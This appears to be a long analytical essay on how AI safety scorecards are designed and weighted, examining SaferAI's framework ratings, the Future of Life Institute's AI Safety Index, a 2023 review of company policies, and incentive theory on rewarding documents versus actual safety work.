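If two indicators measure the same thing, that thing gets the weight of both, which the OECD calls double counting. A publisher can look for double counting by checking which indicators are correlated, but correlated indicators may still measure different things. In one index of how ready countries were for online business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, and the OECD leaves open whether they measured one thing or two. Similarly, AI companies that list risks may also be the ones that test for them. If a publisher dropped the testing indicator as redundant, the scorecard would lose the indicator that is harder to satisfy by writing a document.

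Scorecards also tend to have more indicators where information is easy to find. The OECD cautions that giving more weight to reliable, widely available data can bias an index towards whatever is easy to measure. For AI scorecards, that is mostly company documents. Asking experts to set the weights could correct for this. In the most common method, each expert divides a fixed number of points among the indicators, but the OECD thinks this works best with no more than ten or twelve indicators, and most AI scorecards have several times as many.

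Changing the weights can greatly change the rank of companies in the middle of a scorecard. When the OECD tried different weights on an index of countries' technological achievement, Finland came first every time, but South Korea came fifth with equal weights and second with weights from experts' pairwise comparisons. A publisher can limit the effect of splitting a topic into several indicators by fixing each topic's weight first, as the Future of Life Institute does when it averages six domains. Extra indicators then take weight only from others in the same domain.

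### When documents and safety work compete

So far, we have assumed that each item takes a fixed amount of effort. In practice, the people who write a safety framework may be the ones who would otherwise be running tests. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out how an employer should reward someone who divides their effort between tasks when some are hard to measure.

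The main example was a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder. Opponents thought teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. They thought a fixed salary would be better. One teacher in South Carolina had given her students the answers to improve her own performance rating.

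In the model, the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, and effort has a personal cost. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. With one task that the employer can measure and one that it can't, the best bonus for the measured task has the same sign as

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂.

B₁ is what the employer gains from a little more of the measured task, and B₂ is the gain from a little more of the other. C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. C₁₂ is how much harder it gets when the worker does more of the measured task. (The full formula divides this by a term for risk, which makes the bonus smaller when the measure is noisy or the worker is cautious.)

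Suppose B₁ is 1, B₂ is 3 and C₂₂ is 1. If the tasks don't affect each other, C₁₂ is 0 and the expression equals 1, so a bonus makes sense. If they compete and C₁₂ is 0.5, the expression is −0.5, so the employer would ideally penalise the measured task even though it is useful. If doing one task makes the other easier and C₁₂ is −0.5, the expression is 2.5, so the bonus should be larger than in the first case.

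When a scorecard scores only documents, writing is the measured task, the safety work behind it is the unmeasured task, and a good reputation is the bonus. Whether the points improve safety depends largely on C₁₂, which describes whether work on one task makes the other harder or easier. The two tasks compete if engineers write the framework in hours they would have spent on testing. But testing may become easier if writing the framework forces the company to decide who runs the tests and which result would stop a release.

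Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that paying no bonus is sometimes best. Suppose a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not how carefully the contractor works, and a careless job is worthless. Any bonus for finishing on time leads the contractor to put all their effort into speed and none into care. Without a bonus, the contractor still does a reasonable amount of work and is willing to divide it between speed and care as the homeowner asks. By analogy, a scorecard that rewards only documents could lead companies to do less for safety than they would with no scorecard.

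That conclusion assumes that companies do some safety work without being pushed, and that effort moves freely from testing to writing. The second assumption is doubtful for a large AI company, which can hire more policy staff without taking anyone off testing. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, so that a strong bonus for the measured tasks doesn't draw effort away from the others. Companies with separate policy and testing teams already divide work in a similar way, although the teams still compete for money and executives' attention.

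An employer who can't reward a task directly can still encourage it by reducing the rewards for competing tasks. For a scorecard, this would mean giving fewer points for documents. The alternative is to measure the neglected task as well. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that manufacturers who pay workers by the piece often monitor quality carefully too.

### When a weighted sum can work

Raters may see some evidence of safety work, such as a test report, but a company can improve a report either by running better tests or by writing them up more impressively. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, studied when a scoring rule can get people to choose the kind of effort the evaluator wants.

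In their model, a person has a fixed amount of effort to divide among several actions. The evaluator can't see the actions, only features such as exam marks, each of which rises with effort on certain actions. The evaluator chooses a rule for turning features into a score, and the person then divides their effort to get the highest score possible.

Suppose a student's grade depends on a test and on homework. An hour of studying adds 2 units to each, an hour of cheating adds 3 units to the test only, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 units to the homework only. Cheating raises the test score fastest and copying raises the homework score fastest, but a grading scheme can still make studying the best use of time, because matching an hour of study takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in all. If marks rise in proportion to effort, studying is best whenever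 the test and the homework each count for between a third and two thirds of the grade. If cheating and copying added 5 units an hour, matching an hour of study would take 24 minutes of each, or 48 minutes in all, and no weights would make studying the best use of time.

Kleinberg and Raghavan consider scoring rules in which a better feature never lowers the score and at least one improvement always raises it. They prove that if any such rule can induce a particular mix of effort, some weighted sum can too. So adding up points is not in itself the problem. The company that valued a perfect total at $20 million did no safety work when practice had a weight of 0.3, but it would have paid for full marks on practice at a weight above 0.5.

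Finding the right weights is the hard part. The proof assumes that the evaluator knows how effort turns into features. For a scorecard, that means knowing what documents and tests cost each company and how much they raise the score on each item. The proof also assumes that everyone being scored faces the same costs, but weights that would make Google run more tests might only make a start-up write more documents. Finally, it assumes that people respond perfectly to the rule, but companies may misjudge how raters will read their evidence.

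The theorem doesn't cover pass marks or the minimum rule, because a company can improve an item under those rules without changing its result. Kleinberg and Raghavan left yes-or-no decisions as an open question. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) addresses pass-or-fail rules. It also considers more general costs and people who don't fully understand how the evaluator will judge them.

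### When writing can earn every point

In the same model, redesigning the formula doesn't help if other actions can raise every feature by at least as much as the desired action, for less effort. No rule of the kind Kleinberg and Raghavan consider will then lead a person to take the desired action at all. Someone who was taking it could switch to the easier actions, keep every feature at least as high, and use the effort left over to raise the score further. A pass mark doesn't solve this, since the person would still pass after switching and would save the effort.

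In the example of A and B, an outsider verified the practice scores. Now suppose raters accept each company's own account instead. A real testing programme costs $10 million, but a policy team can write an equally convincing account of one for $200,000. Company A can then score 1.0 on both documents and practice for $1.2 million. It beats B under the weighted sum, the geometric mean and the minimum, and it meets the required minimum on practice.

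The case against additive scoring is limited, because a stricter formula helps only if at least one item is hard to satisfy without doing the safety work. If companies can earn every point more easily by writing documents than by doing that work, no way of combining the scores will fix the problem, and publishers need to change what evidence they accept.

A company that publishes a false account also risks being caught. If the chance of exposure is one in ten, the company would have to expect a loss of about $100 million if caught for lying to cost as much, on average, as a $10 million testing programme. California's maximum fine of $1 million for violating a published framework is far too small on its own, although lost customers or lawsuits might make up the difference. But much of the writing that earns points is truthful. A company that promises to consider more testing next year hasn't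 lied, so penalties for lying wouldn't discourage such promises.

### Where adding up points works well

Adding up points makes sense when a reader would accept more of one item in place of another. More exactly, according to the OECD, the rate at which someone would trade any two items must not depend on the scores for the rest. In the OECD's example, some air pollutants don't meet this condition because they damage plants more in combination than the sum of their separate effects, so a simple total understates the harm. A schedule for safety tests and the tests themselves don't meet it either, because the schedule is worth very little if nobody runs the tests. Disclosure items come closer to meeting it, since a reader can learn something from a company's energy figures whether or not it also publishes its data sources.

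Rating mistakes also distort a sum less than a minimum. Suppose a company deserves a full mark of 1 on each of ten items, but each item has an independent 10% chance of being wrongly scored zero. The company's average would be about 0.9, close to the correct score of 1. Under the minimum rule, its overall score would be zero 65% of the time. A publisher who wants strict minimums therefore needs to apply them to only a few items and check those carefully.

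Points for documents can encourage safety work when writing the documents makes the work easier. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, this corresponds to a negative C₁₂, which describes the company's costs. Even if a test plan and its tests are more valuable together, rewarding the plan won't necessarily produce the tests. A plan that assigns staff, books outside experts and sets a date probably makes the tests easier to run, while a paragraph about the company's commitment to testing probably doesn't.

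Disclosure can also expose a company to checks. The Midas Project could follow up on sixteen companies' promises because the promises were public. If a company publishes the code and prompts for its tests, outsiders can repeat the tests, which makes a false result riskier to report. With enough checking, running the tests could become the easiest way to earn the point, and an additive rubric that rewards documents would then reward safety work too. This requires disclosure specific enough to check and someone with the time and access to check it.

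## Partial credit and vague commitments

Outsiders can check whether a company has kept a promise only if the promise is specific enough to break. A company could break "We will test every model before release" but not "we may test models as appropriate", yet a yes-or-no indicator for having a testing policy could give both the same point. Partial credit lets raters give the second statement less, but how much less depends on their judgment of what a vague commitment is worth, which varies between scorecards.

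### SaferAI's 65 criteria

SaferAI uses partial credit throughout its ratings of safety frameworks. Its rubric has four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers how a company finds out what could go wrong. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which test results would show that a model exceeds that level. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them. SaferAI adapted the rubric's 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and weighted them by how important it thinks they are.

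A criterion's share of the total score is the product of the weights at each level. One criterion is whether the company has a policy of halting development when it can't put the required safeguards in place. It makes up 20% of its group, the group makes up 65% of the risk analysis and evaluation dimension, and that dimension makes up 25% of the total score. This criterion therefore accounts for 0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25, or 3.25%, of the total.

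Each criterion has a checklist, and raters choose one of seven levels: 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. The steps are smaller near the ends because SaferAI thinks the difference between nothing and almost nothing needs more precision than differences in the middle.

When a company can meet the same aim in two ways, SaferAI uses the higher score. Suppose a framework earns 50% for defining its safeguards against misuse and 25% for showing that they are strong enough. Weighted at 60% and 40%, these give a combined score of 40%. If the company's commitment to an outside review of the safeguards earns 75%, that score replaces the 40%. Good independent review can therefore make up for weak public promises. In the latest ratings, no company scored well enough on outside verification of its security or misuse safeguards for this rule to change its score.

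One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores. They read over 100 pages of frameworks and wrote more than 100,000 words explaining their decisions, with quotations, so readers can dispute any score.

Some of the levels are hard to tell apart. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, promises independent internal audits of its compliance with its framework. The paper by Stelling and colleagues gives G42's internal audit score as 10%, 25% and 50% in different places, probably because the raters revised it between drafts. The criterion is worth 2.5% of the total, so the difference between 10% and 50% changes G42's overall score by only one percentage point.

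### Whether the scale rewards detail or commitment

The descriptions of the seven levels mostly concern how much a company has written. A criterion earns 10% for a mention with "almost no details", 25% for "limited information", 50% for "decent information", 75% for "substantial detail" and 90% for "comprehensive detail". None of the descriptions covers whether the company promises to do anything. Taken alone, the scale would favour a long account of safeguards that a company might use over a short promise to use them.

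To prevent this, SaferAI has a separate rule that scores discretionary language, which leaves a company free not to act, lower than a firm commitment. The rule clearly affects some criteria. Anthropic and G42 both scored 90% for sharing information with governments and other companies because they committed to giving specific information to specific recipients. Half of the companies scored 25% or less, some because they wrote only that they "may" or "aim to" share information. Google DeepMind also lost points when it changed "will" to "may" in a sentence about updating its safety arguments.

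On other criteria, companies lost little by hedging. Google DeepMind listed misuse safeguards that it "may include", and OpenAI listed "potential safeguards" without committing to them. Both scored 50% for defining their safeguards, the highest score any company received on that criterion. Companies are scored on whether they define their safeguards precisely, so a company can do fairly well by describing safeguards it hasn't promised to use.

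The scores for halting development are harder to explain. Meta commits to stopping development if its safeguards fail, although only for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are "material and unjustifiable". Stelling and colleagues describe xAI's commitment as heavily hedged, but they report the same score for both companies, 50%, which was also the highest anyone received. (An appendix gives Meta 75%, which fits the wording better but not the published totals.)

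Detail can still deserve points because it lets an auditor check a company's claims. Amazon scored 90% for defining its security measures. Its description runs to nearly three pages and names the encryption standards it uses. xAI scored 0% for writing only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", which gives an auditor almost nothing to check.

The criterion for "tone from the top", which gives credit for language showing a strong commitment to managing risk, is harder to defend. xAI scored 50% on it, partly for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security", but 5% on risk treatment overall. The tone criterion is worth only about 0.8% of the total, so it can't raise a score much. But it has more than four times the weight of the criterion for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports, on which all twelve companies scored zero.

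### What twelve companies scored

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
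| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

The median score in SaferAI's March 2026 paper is 18%. SaferAI deliberately set full marks at a standard that older industries took decades to reach, so Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean that the company manages a third of its risks. Some of the lowest scores are for things nobody in the field knows how to do well yet, such as safeguards against loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developer's wishes. The median for those safeguards is 6%.

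SaferAI also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best provision any company had written for each criterion. The result is 51%, nearly three times the median. (The paper's abstract gives 54%, but the four dimensions average 51%.) SaferAI argues that companies could do much better without inventing anything new.

A policy team could also treat the 51% as a target. Because SaferAI scores only frameworks, the team could reach it by copying other companies' best paragraphs, without running another test. The largest gains would come from governance, where the median company scores 20% and the best provisions combined would score 75%. Closing that gap would add about 14 points to the total. Many of those provisions, such as a risk committee or a named risk officer, are familiar from banking and easy to write down. The median company would gain less than 3 points from risk analysis,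 which requires a company to say how much danger it will accept and how it would measure that danger. No company has written much on this that is worth copying.

Copying a firm promise could still lead a company to do some of the promised work, because it would have to keep the promise or risk a fine under California's law. Stelling and colleagues say that closing the gap would improve safety substantially if better frameworks are associated with lower risk, but they assume that link without testing it.

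Stelling and colleagues found that for 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five with the most capable models (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90% for how often it plans to test its models, while OpenAI and xAI scored zero. The leading companies may have something to learn from Naver, but Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies with less capable models may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they are under less pressure to carry them out.

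G42's third place warrants a separate caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this. Some of the resulting promises could matter a great deal, such as the commitment to annual external audits, which earned G42 90%. But a company that gets drafting help from its rater has an advantage over companies that don't, even if the rater scores everyone honestly. An independent team could rescore G42 to see whether the result holds.

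The ratings have also aged quickly. SaferAI scored the version of Anthropic's policy from May 2025. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company issued five more versions between February and July 2026.

### Why SaferAI stopped scoring model cards

SaferAI's October 2024 ratings also covered research papers and model cards, which are reports that accompany a new model and often contain its test results. SaferAI later dropped these documents for three reasons, including to avoid favouring large companies, which publish more.

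The scorecard was meant to score ongoing commitments, but a model card or paper may describe something a company did only once. For example, Anthropic published research in 2022 on open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has listed in advance. If Anthropic's framework doesn't mention the practice, raters can't tell whether the company still does it. Model cards also vary in depth, even between models from the same company, which makes them hard to score consistently.

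A company can no longer raise its SaferAI score with another research paper. Excluding model cards as well made SaferAI's comparison of promises fairer, but it also removed some of the best public evidence of practice, since companies use model cards to report which tests they ran and what they found. When the July 2025 ratings came out, SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said Google had scored low despite some good safety research because it made few solid commitments.

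A rater who reads only a company's framework can also give too much credit, because a promise earns the same score whether or not the company keeps it. xAI scored 75% for its commitment to tell the public about its models' risks. In July 2025 it had released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having committed to share its evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues accept that they may overrate companies that don't follow through and underrate those that do more than they write.

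### Credit for a threshold, however high

A company can keep every promise and score well on SaferAI's rubric while taking large risks, because the raters don't judge how good its processes are. For example, a company might set its biology threshold at a model that can design and produce a new pandemic virus without human help. That threshold is clear, so it could score well, but a model that walked a novice through making a known virus would not reach it.

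The rubric gives companies credit for stating a risk tolerance, the most harm they are willing to risk, without assessing whether the figure is a good one. xAI refers to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Both scored 50% for describing their tolerance, although OpenAI's figures are at least ten times higher. Neither company says what probability of such harm it would accept, so readers can't tell which is more cautious.

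A company can also earn points by committing to an outside audit and then choose auditors who lack the expertise or independence to find problems. Stelling and colleagues say that judging quality would require internal documents and data on whether the safeguards work, neither of which SaferAI has.

### Five ways to score a vague promise

Suppose a framework contains the sentence "we may consider pausing development if risks are severe", and a rubric gives up to one point for a policy on pausing. A rater could apply at least five rules to score that sentence.

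A rater who accepts the sentence at face value gives it the full point, since the company does have something in writing about pausing.

A rater who discounts discretionary language gives the sentence less credit, perhaps a quarter of a point. The sentence is hedged twice, with "may" and "consider", so it doesn't commit the company to a pause or even to considering one.

Another rater might require a measurable condition. The sentence then earns nothing, because nobody outside the company can tell when risks have become "severe".

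A rater who requires outside evidence gives no credit for a commitment to pause unless someone independent can confirm that the company is ready to pause or has done so.

Finally, a rater might give the sentence a zero, the same score as saying nothing. The company would keep its promise whether it paused, decided against a pause or never discussed one, so readers learn nothing from the sentence about what the company will do.

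Three of these rules give the sentence zero, but they would score revisions of it differently. The company could make the promise firm by changing "may consider pausing" to "will pause". Or it could make the condition measurable by replacing "if risks are severe" with a test result, such as novices using the model completing twice as many steps in planning a biological weapon as novices using a search engine.

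| Rule | Original sentence | Firm promise, vague condition | Hedged promise, measurable condition | Firm promise, measurable condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept at face value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Discount discretionary language | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Require a measurable condition | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Require outside evidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 until someone confirms it |
| Treat discretionary language as silence | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

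Raters need more than one rule about wording to score a commitment. A rater who looks only for hedges gives full marks to "we will pause development if risks are severe", although the company can avoid pausing by never calling a risk severe. If the rater checks only for a measurable condition, a company can get full marks for promising to consider a pause after a specified test result. Multiplying the scores from the two rules gives the full point only to a firm promise with a measurable condition.

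A company can also reserve the right to weaken a commitment depending on what its competitors do. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic said it "might decide to lower" its own requirements if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have similar clauses. Each company's standard then depends on its least careful rival, even though the condition may look measurable because outsiders could in principle check whether a competitor has released such a model.

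Requiring outside evidence is the strictest rule, but it is hard to apply to a promise to pause if something goes wrong, because a careful company may never have to pause. The rater would need other evidence, such as an auditor's confirmation that the company runs the test and that a named person has the authority to stop the work. SaferAI uses a mild version of this rule when it lets outside review replace detailed promises for some criteria.

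Under its written method, SaferAI discounts discretionary language but still gives 10% for a bare acknowledgement. The closest real parallel to the invented sentence is xAI's statement that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system, which earned half marks.

A scorecard meant to hold companies to account should give vague sentences very little credit, though there are reasons to give them some. A company that writes about pausing has at least admitted that it might need to, and its staff can cite the sentence in an argument with management. If hedged sentences earn nothing, a cautious legal department might delete them. Stelling and colleagues also point out that frameworks have two purposes. A company that is still learning how to manage these risks needs room to change its mind, and some people think rigid promises distort its judgement of risk. But regulators and the public need to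 know what the company will do, and a hedged sentence doesn't tell them.

Even a firm commitment can be withdrawn. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from a research organisation that studies AI governance, notes that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. That was much firmer than the invented sentence, but in February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally and published its reasons at length. Points for the promise were fair while it stood, but they rewarded wording that the company was free to change.

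### Measuring vagueness in climate reports

Researchers who study companies' climate reports have tried to measure vagueness automatically. They borrow the term "cheap talk" from game theory, where it means statements that speakers can make without giving anything up and that don't bind them.

*How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives, Corporate Emissions* (Leippold, Bingler and colleagues, 2022) analysed 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020 by companies in the MSCI World index, which covers large firms in developed countries. The researchers adapted ClimateBERT, a language model trained on climate-related text, to find climate commitments in the reports and sort them into precise and imprecise ones. The journal version, *Cheap Talk in Corporate Climate Commitments* (Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, 2024), measures cheap talk as the share of commitments that are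 imprecise, so a report with ten commitments, six of them imprecise, scores 60%.

This method resembles applying the rule that requires a measurable condition to thousands of documents at once. Leippold and colleagues found less cheap talk among companies targeted by initiatives in which investors press firms directly. Voluntary disclosure frameworks, which tell companies what to report but not how to word it, remained susceptible to it. The data are observational, and investors choose which companies to press, so the results are weaker evidence than an experiment would give. Still, they suggest that raters may get more precise commitments by questioning companies about particular sentences than by publishing a template.

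*Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking* (Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, 2022) examined whether voluntary reporting improves how companies manage climate risk, as it is reputed to do. It looked at companies that supported the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, which issued voluntary reporting recommendations. According to *Detecting Greenwashing* (2025), a survey of text analysis in this field, the study found that announcing support did not lead companies to disclose more. Companies also said little about their strategy or their metrics and targets, the areas where readers could most easily hold them to account. AI companies have similarly written more about who sits on their committees than about how much risk they will accept.

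*Detecting Greenwashing* also lists evidence that vague language is associated with bad conduct or a bad reputation. Companies with more negative news coverage had higher cheap talk scores. Companies with larger emissions disclosed more about climate, so more disclosure is not necessarily a good sign. But large emitters have more to report and more critics to answer, so neither result shows that companies are trying to mislead anyone.

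Commitment and precision don't always go together. In *Discourse vs emissions* (2025), 86.5% of firms made explicit climate commitments and 77.6% gave specific, verifiable information. Among the firms without a commitment, 42.9% were specific. It follows that about 17% of the firms with a commitment gave no specifics, and roughly 6% of all firms described concrete actions without making a commitment. A comparable AI company might publish the design and results of its bioweapons tests without making any commitment. A rater who looked only for explicit commitments would give it no credit, although outsiders would learn more from its publication than from an explicit commitment without details.

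The cheap talk score has weaknesses that would carry over to AI frameworks. A precise statement can be false or trivial, and the language model cannot detect either problem. Because the score is a proportion, a company can also lower it by writing more. The company with six imprecise commitments out of ten could add ten precise ones about replacing light bulbs in particular offices, and its score would fall from 60% to 30% even though the six imprecise commitments hadn't changed. AI scorecards have less need to accept these weaknesses, since a few people can read all twelve frameworks. Software would be more useful for comparing successive versions of a framework, where a reader can easily miss a "will" that becomes a "may".

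### How Anthropic scored 82% in 2023 and 34% under SaferAI

In October 2023, just before the first international AI Safety Summit, the UK government published 42 recommended practices for AI companies. At its request, six companies published their safety policies on the same day. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored the policies against the list in a rapid review published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. A company got two points for each practice it met, one for each it "maybe" met and none for each it failed, so the maximum was 84.

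| Company | 2023 review | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 34% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 18% |
| OpenAI | 74% | 33% |
| Amazon | 58% | 18% |
| Meta | 48% | 21% |

The six companies averaged 69% in the 2023 review and 24% under SaferAI's rubric. Most of this 45-point drop probably comes from the change of rubric rather than from worse safety policies. In October 2023, Anthropic was the only one of the six that had published a policy on what it would do as its models became more capable. Google DeepMind and OpenAI were still preparing theirs, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's. By the time SaferAI scored them, all six had frameworks, which should have raised their scores on the subjects SaferAI covers.

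Part of the change comes from how the reviews treat vague claims. In the 2023 review, a company that "maybe" met every practice would have scored 50%. Under SaferAI's scoring, a company that addressed every criterion with limited information would score 25%, or 10% if it barely mentioned them.

Generous credit for uncertain cases explains at most 18 of the 48 percentage points between Anthropic's two scores. Its 82% corresponds to 69 of the 84 points. It could have earned them by clearly meeting as few as 27 practices and maybe meeting the other 15, or by clearly meeting as many as 34 and maybe meeting one. With 15 maybes, it would still have scored 64% if none of them had earned credit.

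The same partial credit could account for far more of the lowest-scoring companies' results. Meta's 48% is about 40 points, which it could in theory have earned with 40 "maybe" ratings and without clearly meeting any practice.

Most of Anthropic's remaining gap must come from what the raters asked for and which documents they read. The government's list covered broad subjects, including safety research, data audits and security. SaferAI looks for particular mechanisms, such as a stated probability of harm, and gives full marks only for the highest standard. Even a company that adopted every competitor's best provision would score only 51% with SaferAI, well below Anthropic's 82%.

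An indicator can be as vague as a company's promise. All six companies met the recommendation to "conduct research to advance AI safety", which Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues acknowledge may be too broad. A company could satisfy it with one paper or with a hundred researchers. SaferAI's checklists are more specific, although the one for tone from the top is nearly as vague.

The documents differed in purpose as well as date. In 2023 the companies were answering a government request, and their scores depended partly on how well they understood it. Anthropic lost points on data audits because it seems to have thought the government was asking only about users' data, not about training data in general. SaferAI's raters applied their criteria to frameworks that most companies had written without those criteria in mind. A company naturally scores higher when it writes to the raters' criteria, as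 IBM did for the transparency index.

The 2023 team published its scoring spreadsheet, so readers can change the value of a "maybe" and see how the totals change. Raters would have to score the 2023 policies with SaferAI's criteria, or the newer frameworks with the government's list, to tell whether differences in scores come from the documents or the rubrics.

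## Letter grades from expert panels

For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts gives companies letter grades. An expert giving an overall grade can consider anything relevant, including broken promises, whereas a rater with a checklist can mark a company down for breaking a promise only if the checklist covers it. Relying on expert judgement makes it harder for a company to earn a good grade through published documents alone, but it also makes the grades harder for outsiders to check.

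### How the Safety Index produces a grade

The July 2026 edition covers nine companies. The Future of Life Institute chose them mainly for the capability of their models, using a public leaderboard, and included at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, by the company and by outsiders |
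| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | The published framework, using SaferAI's four dimensions |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Technical disclosure, voluntary commitments, incident reports, lobbying |

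For each indicator, staff prepared a sheet with a definition, related laws and the evidence on each company. The sheets fill about 85 pages and summarise the companies' documents under common headings, so reviewers don't have to read every document. The entry on biological risk, for example, lists a company's conclusion about its model, its reasons, the tests it ran and how it ran them. For DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, the entry is just "Not Mentioned".

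The institute also sent the companies a survey of 34 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing. The others cover outside testing, the use of models inside the company, and safety practices. The institute publishes the answers in full and asks companies to leave out anything confidential. The survey therefore produces new disclosures but no private records that reviewers could check them against.

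On June 3, 2026, the institute gave the evidence to seven reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the governance researcher Robert Trager, and Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise. A short scale describes what each grade means. In governance, an A requires "clear, enforceable accountability across all levels", while a C requires only basic mechanisms. Reviewers decide how much each indicator matters within a domain, and explaining their weighting in a comment is optional.

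The institute then converts the grades to points, with 4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and so on down to 0 for an F. Adding a plus or minus to a grade changes the points by about 0.3. The institute averages the reviewers' points within each domain and then averages the six domains. Suppose four reviewers grade a company's governance and give it B, B, C and D. The domain score is (3 + 3 + 2 + 1) / 4, or 2.25. If the reviewer who gave the D had given a B, the domain score would be 2.75 and the overall score would rise by 0.5 / 6, or about 0.08.

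This mix of holistic and additive scoring lets reviewers weigh trade-offs within a domain but not between domains. A reviewer can decide that a company's treatment of one whistleblower outweighs a well-written policy, because both belong to governance. But the averaging formula determines how much good disclosure offsets a weak plan for existential safety, and it gives the ten indicators on information sharing the same total weight as the four on governance.

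### What nine companies scored

| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
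| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F (0.33) |

(One passage in the institute's report gives OpenAI a C+, but 2.28 falls just short of the 2.3 points needed.)

The same three companies led in every domain, and all three got their best grade for information sharing. As a group, the nine companies also did best in that domain and worst in existential safety, where the highest grade was a D+. Reviewers found that even the three leaders had "no explicit safety strategy" for existential risk. The three scored above the rest because of their research and their support for outside researchers.

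Small differences between overall scores mean little. Z.ai leads Alibaba by 0.01 points. If five reviewers graded a domain, one of them could close that gap by raising Alibaba's grade in that domain from D to D+.

The Future of Life Institute published earlier editions in November 2024, July 2025 and December 2025. Between the December and 2026 editions, Meta's overall grade rose, while the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell. Some of these shifts may reflect changes in the assessment and its evidence rather than in company conduct. The 2026 edition added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, and Trager joined the panel. For the first time, xAI did not answer the survey, which left reviewers with less evidence about it.

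### The scores without Information Sharing

If companies got high grades mainly for publishing information, their scores should fall sharply when the Information Sharing domain is removed. The institute publishes only letter grades for each domain, so readers can only estimate the drop.

The institute rounds scores down to a letter grade. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 is closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but the company got a C+. A B+ in a domain therefore probably means a score from 3.3 to just under 3.7, and an F could be anything below 0.7. This explains why every company's published score is higher than the average of its six letters. Mistral's letters average 0.12, for example, while its overall score is 0.33.

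Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 is an average across six domains, so its domain scores total 15.96 points. Subtracting 3.3 to 3.7 points for information sharing leaves 12.26 to 12.66, an average of 2.45 to 2.53 over the other five domains. The same calculation for all nine companies gives these results.

| Company | Published score | Estimate without Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.45–2.53 |
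| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.14–2.20 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.81–1.87 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.24–1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.80–0.86 |
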